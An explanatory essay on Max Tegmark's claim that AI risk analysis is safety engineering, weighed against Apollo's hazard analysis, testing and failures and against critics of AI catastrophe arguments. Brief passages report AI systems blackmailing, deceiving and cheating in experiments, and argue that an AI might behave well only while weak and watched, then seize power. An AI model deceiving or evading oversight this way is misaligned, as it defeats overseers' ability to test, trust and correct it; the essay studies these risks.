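# Max Tegmark's case that AI risk analysis is safety engineering, not scaremongering

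## What Tegmark argues, and where he says it

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. He worked for about twenty-five years on cosmology and quantum information before his research turned to machine learning in the 2010s. In books, talks and interviews he argues that advanced artificial intelligence could go catastrophically wrong, and that people should work out how before they build it. Some listeners call this scaremongering. Tegmark answers that NASA thought through everything that could go wrong before it sent astronauts to the Moon on Apollo 11 in 1969, and that this was safety engineering.

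Safety engineering means finding how a system could cause harm and changing its design or operation to prevent that harm. Scaremongering means spreading fear that the evidence does not warrant. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. He thinks AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence because it could design AI at least as well as people can, and so could drive further progress itself, perhaps much faster than human researchers would. He calls that possibility controversial.

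### The charge

The charge of scaremongering predates Tegmark's reply to it. He founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In those years, he recalls in *Life 3.0*, mainstream AI researchers often dismissed talk of AI risk as "Luddite scaremongering" meant to hold up progress. Many of the researchers he knew who were worried hesitated to say so, for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes.

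The institute planned its first big conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, with this in mind. It barred the press and chose the least alarming title the organisers could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". More than eight thousand people signed the open letter that came out of the meeting. In the book's epilogue, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark says the aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", with less bickering about how worried to be and more agreement on research that could start right away.

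Tegmark accepts that some warnings about AI are scaremongering. In the book, he blames tabloids for it, with their armed robots and shiny red eyes, and sympathises with roboticists such as Rodney Brooks who feel unfairly demonised. He writes that robots turning conscious or evil is the scenario his AI colleagues *don't* worry about.

### The book's version

*Life 3.0* came out in August 2017. The passage closest to Tegmark's later argument is in chapter 3, in a section called "Bugs vs. Robust AI". He begins by saying that people have always made technology safe by learning from mistakes. They invented fire, messed up repeatedly, and then invented the fire extinguisher, the fire exit and the fire department. They crashed cars and then invented seat belts and air bags. This worked because the accidents stayed few and small enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm. He argues that as technology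 grows more powerful, it will inevitably reach a point where a single accident could outweigh all the benefits. He concludes that we should "rely less on the trial-and-error approach to safety engineering" and invest in preventing accidents from happening even once, just as society already spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. He mentions accidental nuclear war and a bioengineered pandemic as possible cases, but says that his conclusion doesn't depend on such extreme examples.

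Tegmark's position in the book is milder than what he later said on stage. In the book, he asks for a shift of degree and counts trial and error as one approach to safety engineering. In the talks and interviews, he uses the term to mean planning ahead and treats learning from mistakes as its opposite.

The section next describes four failed space missions, all uncrewed. The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded thirty-seven seconds after its launch in June 1996 because its software handled a number too large for the 16 bits set aside for it. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter broke up in the Martian atmosphere because two parts of its software used different units of force. NASA's 1962 Mariner 1 mission to Venus failed because of an incorrect punctuation mark, and a missing hyphen caused the Soviet probe Phobos 1 to receive an end-of-mission command on its way to Mars.

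Tegmark uses them to teach verification, which means making sure that software meets all its requirements. Verification is one of four fields of technical safety research he sets out. The others are validation, which means checking that the requirements and assumptions were right; security against deliberate attack; and control, a human operator's ability to monitor a system and change what it does. He gives the Moon landings half a sentence in this section, as something computers made possible.

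### The spoken versions

Within weeks of publication, Tegmark used the Apollo program as an example in an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. *Just because we don't know quite what will go wrong* (jessymeyer, 2017) reposted his answer that September. Tegmark says that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no excuse for not thinking about it. He defines safety engineering as thinking hard about possible failures in order to prevent them. He adds that many people confuse this with alarmism, but that the leaders of the Apollo program were not being alarmist when they did it.

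Later that year he used the fire extinguisher and NASA examples together in *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. He applies the lesson to nuclear weapons as much as to AI, and compares the world's leaders, with their 14,000 hydrogen bombs, to a kindergarten class with a box of hand grenades. He also says explicitly that NASA worked out how to avoid the failures it had thought of, a step he mostly leaves out of the other versions.

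Tegmark spoke at the Boston Global Forum on 12 December 2017, and the Michael Dukakis Institute published the talk in question-and-answer form. In it he calls for a "red team" approach, in which a group attacks its own side's plans to find the weak points.

Tegmark gives the fullest version in his 2018 TED talk, and Amara, a subtitling platform, has a transcript. He tells the audience that NASA was putting astronauts on top of tanks of explosive fuel and sending them where no one could help them. The last detail matters to the argument because it means the Apollo crew could not count on a rescue if something broke. He repeated the passage almost word for word that June in VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, and added that the real threat is complacency, by which he meant refusing to do the engineering and the planning.

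| Version | The charge | Learning from mistakes | What the space example shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0*, August 2017 (Tegmark) | "Luddite scaremongering" (chapter 1) | Fire extinguisher, seat belt, air bag | Four missions lost to software errors |
| IEEE Spectrum, September 2017 (jessymeyer) | "alarmism" | Not in the answer | Forethought "ultimately led to the success of the mission" |
| Motherboard, 2017 (Vice) | "Luddite scaremongering" | Fire extinguisher | Forethought is "the reason" NASA landed astronauts safely |
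| Boston Global Forum, December 2017 (Michael Dukakis Institute) | "scare-mongering" | Fire extinguisher, seat belt, airbag, traffic light | Safety engineering "guaranteed success" |
| TED, 2018 (Amara) | "Luddite scaremongering" | Fire extinguisher, seat belt, airbag, traffic light | Safety engineering "ensured the success" |
| VentureBeat, June 2018 (VentureBeat) | "scaremongering" | Fire extinguisher | Safety engineering "was required to ensure the success" |

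From the Motherboard interview onward, Tegmark presents the argument in nearly the same order: fire, the extinguisher, a technology too powerful for that method, the accusation of scaremongering, and NASA. He includes the seat belt only sometimes. His claim about the mission varies more. Saying that forethought led to success makes it a cause, perhaps one of several. "Guaranteed" and "ensured" are much stronger, since they imply that the mission could not fail once NASA had done the engineering. The VentureBeat wording instead makes the engineering necessary, which leaves room for other things NASA also needed.

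Tegmark probably says "guaranteed" for emphasis, since his own chapter 3 discusses NASA's failures with Mariner 1 and the Mars Climate Orbiter. His argument holds as long as forethought made success a good deal more likely.

### The other rocket

In both the Boston and the TED talks, Tegmark uses Apollo 11 to make a second point, which is easy to confuse with the safety argument. He says that a rocket needs power, but you also have to steer it and decide where you want to go, an idea he credits to Tallinn. In Boston he joked that NASA did not light the engines first and only then wonder about the steering, or whether to try Mars.

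In AI, the power is the systems' growing ability. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself and surpassed software that people had spent decades writing. Steering means winning what he calls the wisdom race, between the power of a technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The destination is the kind of society people want once machines can do everything. Tegmark admits he has found little agreement on that. In an opinion poll his side ran, most respondents wanted superintelligence, but they differed over who should be in charge and disagreed totally about what role humans should have.

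In his TED talk, Tegmark makes the safety-engineering argument during the part on steering, which is probably why it gets confused with Tallinn's rocket metaphor, but the two are separate claims. The safety argument is about how a given project could fail. Tallinn's metaphor is also about whether the project's goal is worthwhile, since a perfectly safe rocket can still fly to the wrong place. Only the safety argument answers the charge of scaremongering.

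At first, Tegmark's call to steer AI did not include slowing it down. In Boston he compared the wisdom race to a marathon, which you can win by running faster or by slowing your rivals, and he called slowing AI down "both unrealistic and undesirable". He later moved far from that position, first with the institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause, described in Time's *Max Tegmark*, and then with the call for a ban on superintelligence in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

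### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

Tegmark's safety argument can be reduced to five statements, the last of which is the conclusion. The numbering is not his.

1. Listing how a project could fail, in order to prevent it, is safety engineering and not scaremongering.
2. Apollo 11 succeeded because NASA did this.
3. Where one accident could be irrecoverable, learning from mistakes is not enough.
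4. AGI is such a technology.
5. So we should think through its failures in advance, and doing so is not scaremongering.

The conclusion makes two claims that rest on different premises. The first, that we should think through the failures, follows from premises 3 and 4, with Apollo as evidence that this kind of thinking helps. The second, that doing so is not scaremongering, follows from premise 1. A person can therefore accept one claim without the other. Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that superhuman AGI would not arrive in his lifetime. Someone with that view can reject premise 4 and call the work a waste of time, while granting that the people doing it are engineers of a sort.

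Premise 1 depends on the words "in order to prevent it". A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the conditions under which a system could cause harm. Both a hazard analysis and a tabloid can list ways for AI to kill everyone, but the analysis leads to changes in the system, while the tabloid uses its list to sell papers.

In the TED talk, Tegmark states the strong form of premise 3, that people have to succeed at the first attempt because there may never be a second. He gave VentureBeat the example of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, after which nobody would be in a position to discuss lessons learned. The book sets a lower threshold, an accident whose harm exceeds all the benefits, which a society might survive and do better next time. This report uses the higher threshold for premise 3 because the contrast with fire extinguishers is strongest there.

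The argument depends most on premise 4, which Tegmark defends with examples of animals. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos. He writes in the book that we control tigers because we are smarter, so if we stop being the smartest on the planet, we may also lose control. The mistake would then be irrecoverable, because people who have lost control of a system can no longer correct it.

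At TED, Tegmark defines AGI as AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks, but some minutes later he says that AGI is "by definition smarter than us". The rhino comparison requires a machine well ahead of people, so premise 4 depends on the step from AGI to superintelligence. A reader who expects that step to be slow, or to leave time for repairs, can believe in AGI and still doubt the premise.

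Tegmark argues that the danger doesn't have to be very likely to justify safety research. The book compares such research to home insurance, which is worth buying when the chance of a fire is merely non-negligible. He also thinks the work should start at once, even if human-level AGI is far off. When the institute polled the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, their median guess for its arrival was 2055, and some said hundreds of years or more. But some of the safety problems might take decades to solve, so he didn't want to leave them until "the night before some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch the thing on. The insurance comparison supports only what Tegmark calls a "modest" investment in safety research, not more drastic measures.

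## What NASA did to make Apollo safe

Tegmark told his TED audience that NASA "systematically thought through everything that could go wrong". According to premise 2, this is why Apollo 11 succeeded. NASA's engineers described their methods in technical reports, which support much of the claim. The reports also describe hazards that NASA missed, including a fire that killed three astronauts on the ground.

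### Designing around failure

According to Kleinknecht in *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity*, the spacecraft's designers started from the rule that, where possible, no single failure should kill a crew member or stop the mission. A second failure in the same area should still leave the crew able to abort.

Apollo engineers used failure modes and effects analysis. For each part, they listed the ways it could fail, worked out what each failure would do to the spacecraft and crew, and looked for a remedy. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave guidelines for finding the parts that contributed most to unreliability and danger. According to Levine's *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*, every potential failure had to be addressed with a design change, a test, a quality check or some combination of these. About 500 reliability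 staff worked on Apollo at NASA and its main contractors.

The valves on the service module's main engine show how this worked. The engine slowed the spacecraft into lunar orbit and later pushed it back towards Earth. According to NASA's *Service Propulsion*, the crew had only one such engine. Its fuel and oxidizer ignited on contact, so opening the valves started the engine and closing them stopped it.

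If a propellant valve stuck closed, no propellant would reach the engine, and a crew in lunar orbit might have no way home. NASA therefore added a second path for the propellant, parallel to the first. If a valve stuck open, the engine would keep burning after it should have stopped and push the spacecraft off course, so NASA added a second valve further along the same pipe. It needed both remedies because, with two valves in a pipe, either one can stick closed and block the flow. *Apollo Spacecraft Liquid Primary Propulsion Systems* (Spencer and Smithson, 1966) describes a layout with two parallel paths, valves in series on each, and a separate supply of nitrogen gas to open each path.

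Suppose each valve has a one in a thousand chance of sticking closed. An engine with a single valve would then have a one in a thousand chance of being lost. With two paths of two valves each, each path has about a two in a thousand chance of being blocked, but the engine is lost only if both are blocked, so the chance falls to about four in a million. This calculation assumes that the valves fail independently. If all four share a design fault, or if one accident damages both paths, the second path gives much less protection.

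The lunar module had a separate abort guidance system that could take the crew back to orbit if the main guidance system failed. The two systems had completely different hardware and software, so they were unlikely to contain the same programming error, though Kleinknecht says this wasn't the basic reason for using different designs. Some parts had no backup. The main engine had only one combustion chamber, so the designers gave it a rugged lining that wore away gradually and was unlikely to fail suddenly. They also used gas pressure to feed the propellant, which avoided the complications of pumps.

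### Rules, aborts and rehearsals

Flight controllers planned in much the same way for failures during the mission. They wrote mission rules, agreements between controllers, crew and managers about what to do when something went wrong. The rules also set "go/no-go" points, where controllers checked the spacecraft and crew before committing them to the next stage.

*Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, by Kranz and Covington, describes a rule for what to do if a critical system lost its backup during the lunar module's descent. For the first five minutes, the descent stage still had enough propellant to climb back to orbit, so it was better to abort. After that, it was usually better to land and take off again about two hours later, because this gave the controllers time to analyse the fault and let the crew fly the normal ascent, which they had practised most.

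Agreeing on a rule could take a long argument. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) gives an example from Apollo 11. Planners found that for some landing sites the lunar module would lose its data link with Earth between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Managers rejected the contractors' proposed hardware and software changes because of weight, schedule and cost. The controllers wanted the crew to turn the craft so that its antenna pointed the right way. The crew thought voice contact was enough, and didn't want to commit to the manoeuvre before trying it in a simulator. The crew eventually agreed to make the turn if necessary, and after the simulations everyone accepted that a constant link wasn't essential, as long as controllers had enough data for each go/no-go decision.

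The simulations started about three months before a launch. Staff fed invented failures into the control centre, and the controllers and crew responded as if they were flying. When a rule proved wrong or took too long to apply, the controllers rewrote it and tried again, repeating this until lift-off.

A separate Safety Office looked for hazards to the crew. *Apollo Experience Report* (Rice, 1975) describes eleven moonwalk hazards that the office listed before Apollo 11. For example, lunar dust might catch fire on contact with the oxygen in the cabin, or an astronaut might trip over the television cable, or fall and be unable to get up before his supplies ran out. The office recommended ways to reduce these risks, and the teams responsible accepted most of the recommendations. The office also examined what would happen to the plutonium in the mission's scientific equipment if the crew had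 to turn back and the capsule holding it fell to Earth. The analysts concluded that the capsule would survive. On Apollo 13, the lunar module fell back into the atmosphere with such a capsule on board, and no plutonium escaped.

Keyser reports, as do Kranz and Covington, that NASA had already analysed about 80% of the problems that came up in flight, and that controllers readily solved the rest with the same reasoning. All three helped to run the system and were recommending it, so the figure may be too high. Even if it is right, it falls short of "everything". It also counts large and small problems together, so we can't tell from it whether the other 20% included the most dangerous ones.

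### The fire, the alarms and the oxygen tank

NASA's worst failure of foresight in the Apollo program came before any crew had flown. On 27 January 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, in the spacecraft for the mission now known as Apollo 1. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc. Pressure inside the cabin held the inner hatch shut, and the crew died from toxic gases.

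The investigators found, in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, that the organisations in charge of the test had "failed to identify it as being hazardous", and that nobody had prepared for an escape or rescue from a fire inside the cabin. No fire or medical team was standing by. According to the NASA history *Moonport*, the space centre normally took special precautions for hazardous tests, but didn't take them here because NASA had not classed this one as hazardous.

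NASA overlooked the danger of fire in pure oxygen, although its own records and other people's described such fires. A Senate committee, in findings excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), could find no adequate explanation for the oversight. Officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition, and the committee concluded that a long run of successful tests in pure oxygen had made NASA complacent. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program and had insisted that there would be no fire unless "there's a spark or the astronauts bring cigarettes aboard", and the astronaut Frank Borman, who admitted that "none of us gave any serious consideration" to a fire in the spacecraft.

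Some of the methods that Tegmark praises date from after the fire. Rice says that NASA's safety staff had lost touch with the engineers as the program grew, and that the fire made a reorganisation necessary. NASA then began formal hazard analysis of each mission, which produced lists like the one for the moonwalk. Engineers also fitted a new hatch that a crewman could open in less than ten seconds with one arm movement. Failure modes and effects analysis was already in use but hadn't prevented the fire.

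About five minutes into Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, the lunar module's computer raised the first of a series of alarms. Steve Bales, a 27-year-old controller, had to decide almost at once whether to continue or abort the landing. The crew continued and landed. The computer had an alarm for this condition, so the programmers must have foreseen something like it. But Bales still had to judge what the alarm meant for this landing, so the episode is evidence that trained people matter as well as complete lists of what could go wrong.

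In April 1970, an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the cause to a mistaken test procedure that put too high a voltage through the tank's thermostat switches and fused them shut. The tank later overheated, which damaged the insulation on its wiring, and a short circuit during the flight started a fire. The explosion also damaged the other oxygen tank. The valve arithmetic is weak because it doesn't account for a single accident like this one, which took out both a part and its backup.

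The Apollo 13 crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Kleinknecht credits both NASA's planned emergency procedures and the ingenuity of the people involved. Rice, however, writes that NASA had adequately identified and resolved the hazards of its crewed flights except for the 1967 fire "and perhaps the Apollo 13 mission".

### The odds of getting home

NASA also tried to calculate the chances of success. Early in the program, Shea's team estimated that thirty astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon, even if every system worked as well as any before it. Jones (2018) reports in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* that a later analysis put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA's Administrator feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped calculating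 them.

The estimate was far too low for the spacecraft that flew. Crews attempted seven landings and made six. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the odds of doing that well would have been about one in ten million. Pate-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that the analysts had used conservative failure figures for each subsystem, and the effect of that caution compounds quickly when the figures are combined. If a mission needs a hundred subsystems to work and each has a 97% chance, the chance that they all work is just under 5%. If each has a 99.5% chance, the chance that they all work is about 61%.

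The early numbers may still have been useful. Jones argues that engineers worked intensely to improve the odds because they knew how bad they were. If so, a forecast could have been reasonable when it was made but wrong by the time of the flight. Public opinion was also not NASA's only reason for distrusting the figures. Levine describes a policy of not relying on reliability numbers alone, and of using failure analysis and tests to show that a design was safe.

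Jones thinks NASA did lasting damage by giving up numerical risk estimates. NASA designed the Space Shuttle without them, and Jones blames this for the crew having no way to escape. Before the Challenger disaster, managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, while later analyses put it at roughly 1 in 100. Jones's explanation is not the standard one, since the official investigations put more weight on poor communication and a weak safety culture. But the Shuttle's engineers also had lists of failure modes, and managers still underestimated the overall risk.

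The decision to stop the calculations is an awkward example for Tegmark's opponents. The Administrator suppressed serious engineering work because it would sound alarming.

### The test flights

George Low, who took over the spacecraft program after the fire, credited the spacecraft's reliability mostly to testing. *What Made Apollo A Success* (Low, 1970) reports that among components otherwise ready to install, 5% failed vibration tests and 10.3% failed thermal tests. Low thought that without these tests, NASA would probably not have landed on the Moon by then.

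NASA tested the whole system in stages too. Seven flights led up to the landing, starting in November 1967.

| Flight | Crew | Main purpose | Faults in Low's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | No | First flight of the Saturn V rocket; heat shield | Not included |
| Apollo 5 | No | Lunar module's engines and guidance | Not included |
| Apollo 6 | No | Second flight of the Saturn V | Not included |
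| Apollo 7 | Yes | Command and service module in Earth orbit | 22 |
| Apollo 8 | Yes | Command and service module in lunar orbit | 8 |
| Apollo 9 | Yes | Both spacecraft together in Earth orbit | 26 |
| Apollo 10 | Yes | Both spacecraft in lunar orbit | 38 |
| Apollo 11 | Yes | Landing | 22 |

Although Apollo 4 went almost perfectly, NASA repeated the test with Apollo 6. Defects that hadn't shown up the first time caused major failures, and engineers changed the hardware before the rocket flew again. They also investigated smaller faults. On Apollo 10, the temperature of a fuel cell began to fluctuate in lunar orbit. This did no harm, but engineers couldn't be sure that it never would, so they reproduced the effect on the ground and worked out how to stop it before Apollo 11. Low says that engineers dealt with every recorded fault before the next flight, usually in about six weeks.

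He also explains how NASA chose the size of each step. Too small a step would expose a crew to the usual dangers of spaceflight without teaching the engineers much, while too large a step would demand more than people could learn and practise in the time available.

It is hard to use Apollo as an example of planning ahead *instead of* learning from mistakes, because NASA did both, and much of its planning was about where to make the mistakes. In his book, Tegmark argues only for relying less on trial and error, which fits this history better than what he says in his talks. A weaker form of premise 2 still holds, which is that forethought made a successful landing much more likely, together with years of tests that exposed what the forethought had missed.

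Tegmark can reasonably reply that NASA ran tests and accepted smaller losses first so that it wouldn't have to learn from a disaster during the Moon landing itself. An engine failure in lunar orbit could kill three astronauts, while the same failure on a test stand would cost money. On this view, staged testing is part of safety engineering. Apollo supports the argument for projects that can fail safely on a small scale first, and AI may or may not be one of them.

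The reply fits Apollo 6 better than Apollo 1. The Apollo 1 fire was not a planned test, and NASA's planners should have learned its lessons without it. Investigators later reproduced the fire closely in a full-scale model of the cabin. NASA could have done that beforehand, with nobody inside, but its managers saw no reason to test for a danger they had already dismissed. Because the accident happened on the ground, the program survived it, and NASA had twenty-one months to make changes before the first crew flew.

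## Whether the comparison holds for advanced AI

NASA's engineers had drawings of the engine that would bring the Apollo crew home and could test how its valves failed, but nobody has drawings of a superintelligence or a way to safely test how one would fail. Some critics of Tegmark's comparison think AI will be easier to make safe than he suggests, while others think making it safe will be much harder than a Moon landing.

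### Planning for a machine nobody has designed

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in 2017 that safety work on superintelligence was premature because nobody knew what form it would take. Tegmark's answer, that ignorance is no excuse for not thinking ahead, is fair, but thinking ahead is of limited use to an engineer when the machine is unknown. NASA added a second path for the propellant because it knew that a valve could stick closed. Engineers who have only a general worry that AI might escape human control don't know which part to change.

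LeCun has since made the point with jet engines. In a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview he gave as Meta's chief AI scientist, he adds that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, but a great deal to design one that doesn't. This is a fair criticism of anyone who only lists possible failures, but premise 1 isn't a defense of such people.

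LeCun himself proposes a safety feature for a machine that nobody has built. In the same interview, he says he has thought for years about how to make superintelligent AI safe. His proposal, which may or may not work, is to hard-wire objectives into the system so that it can't produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

His objection is also weaker than it was in 2017, because researchers can now examine highly capable systems and start a hazard analysis from specific failures. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, AI systems have blackmailed, deceived and cheated in experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour.

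LeCun can still object that language models are the wrong machines to analyze. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs because language models are poor at predicting the results of actions and using those predictions to plan. If he is right, some current safety research concerns a design that engineers will abandon. Otherwise, engineers already know roughly what the machine will look like, and the safety work is late. LeCun told TIME that the success of language models had surprised him, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast of their limits.

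### Jets and rhinos

LeCun also uses jets to explain how he thinks AI will become safe. Airliners took decades of fine-tuning, and nobody put a thousand people on an untested jet. He expects AI to improve in the same way. Mistakes may hurt some people, as they have with cars and planes, but he says they won't wipe out humanity.

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from those mistakes because each crash killed a limited number of people and left others alive to investigate it. LeCun's comparison therefore doesn't dispute premise 3 but assumes that premise 4 is false. It works only if an AI accident would be more like a plane crash than like the extinction of the rhinos in Tegmark's example.

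One argument for the plane crash comparison is that intelligent machines would have no wish to take over. LeCun says the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without it. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, similarly argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He thinks they have projected the habits of one competitive primate onto computers. This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but not to Tegmark's rhino example, which doesn't depend on a wish to dominate.

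Pinker's better argument is that a superintelligent system would depend on people for its power. They would have to build its processors and connect it to the world, and without their cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He says it would also have to learn about the world by testing explanations against reality, which takes time however fast the computer runs. This challenges the step from AGI to superintelligence on which premise 4 depends.

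*The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Go to argue that the step could be short. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But AI can practise Go by playing itself millions of times, whereas a new drug has to be tested in a trial, so the step probably takes longer in some fields than in others. Pinker's brain in a vat is less reassuring, because people have good commercial reasons to connect AI to the world and let it act without supervision.

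### Would engineers make it safe anyway?

Pinker doubts that safety needs a special effort. He calls the disaster scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". He adds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly forget to include it.

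The Apollo 1 fire, which NASA hadn't tested for, is a problem for this view, and the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a bigger one, because engineers had identified the danger and the disaster still happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the Shuttle's boosters, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation. Thiokol's managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died.

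Some people who share Pinker's doubts about an AI catastrophe trust industry less than he does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety extremely common. Their examples include American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines, as well as early aviation. In each case, companies could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety, and the race ended when regulation shifted those costs to the companies. This suggests that engineers routinely build in safety mainly after someone has made their employers care about it.

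### Small failures first

Narayanan and Kapoor still think that AI can become safe through gradual correction. They expect organisations to require a system to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help catch it.

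This is close to how NASA worked up to the landing through a series of test flights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, doubt that the method would work for advanced AI. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, people can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. NASA never had this problem, because a valve can't detect whether it is on a test stand or in lunar orbit and change its behaviour to suit.

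Experiments can still be useful under their argument. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times and still get only one chance to stay in business. Premise 3 can hold with any amount of trial and error on smaller problems, as long as one larger failure would be final.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post have pressed him on how much the smaller problems can teach. One quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another argues that the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still apply to strong ones, and that historical analogies can't settle this. That seems right. The deception that researchers have already caught is evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears while people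 can still correct it, but it can't show how much they have missed. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects problems to be particularly likely when systems become more powerful than humans, because they could then do a much wider range of things.

Because developers find it hard to identify risks before they release a system, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of accidents and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Much of this is advance planning, like NASA's emergency procedures. Resilience is a good strategy for any disaster that people can recover from, so the remaining disagreement with Tegmark is about the unrecoverable kind described in premise 4.

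### Long odds and eight billion people

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that premise 4 deserves attention even if it is probably false. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already work like this, accepting many false alarms so that they rarely send home someone who is having a heart attack.

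Suppose Apollo 11 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its three astronauts, which is 0.003 expected deaths. If advanced AI had the same chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be 8 million. The chance of an AI catastrophe would have to fall to about 1 in 2.7 trillion for its expected deaths to match Apollo's.

| Chance that everyone exposed dies | Expected deaths, crew of 3 | Expected deaths, 8 billion people |
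|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000003 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0000003 | 800 |

The last row uses Price's figure for commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He offers it as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

The table doesn't show which row is correct. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither method is available for AI risk, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. People who expect 80 million deaths will disagree with people who expect 8,000 about how much to give up to prevent them.

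Price argues that a catastrophe deserves attention if nobody can confidently rule it out, even without an exact probability, and he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside. Taken alone, this rule would let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price guards against this by listening to experts, and he notes that many of the field's leading scientists share the worry. His rule also applies to dangers created by the remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophes more likely, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it.

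Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Although the danger was speculative, they kept measuring the asteroid, and the new measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more money for research on AI risks, so their position is compatible with the modest investment that Tegmark asked for in his book.

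### Who takes the risk

The danger of Apollo 11 fell mainly on three volunteers who knew the spacecraft well and could argue with the controllers about how to fly it. One agency was responsible for their safety and could postpone the launch. Several competing companies are developing AI, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in what those companies build.

Price draws a similar contrast with Challenger. NASA and Thiokol had people with the authority to weigh the engineers' warning, but they failed to heed it. In 2023, he wrote that AI didn't yet have institutions to do that job. This is a serious gap in Tegmark's comparison, because a hazard analysis only helps if someone has the power to act on it.

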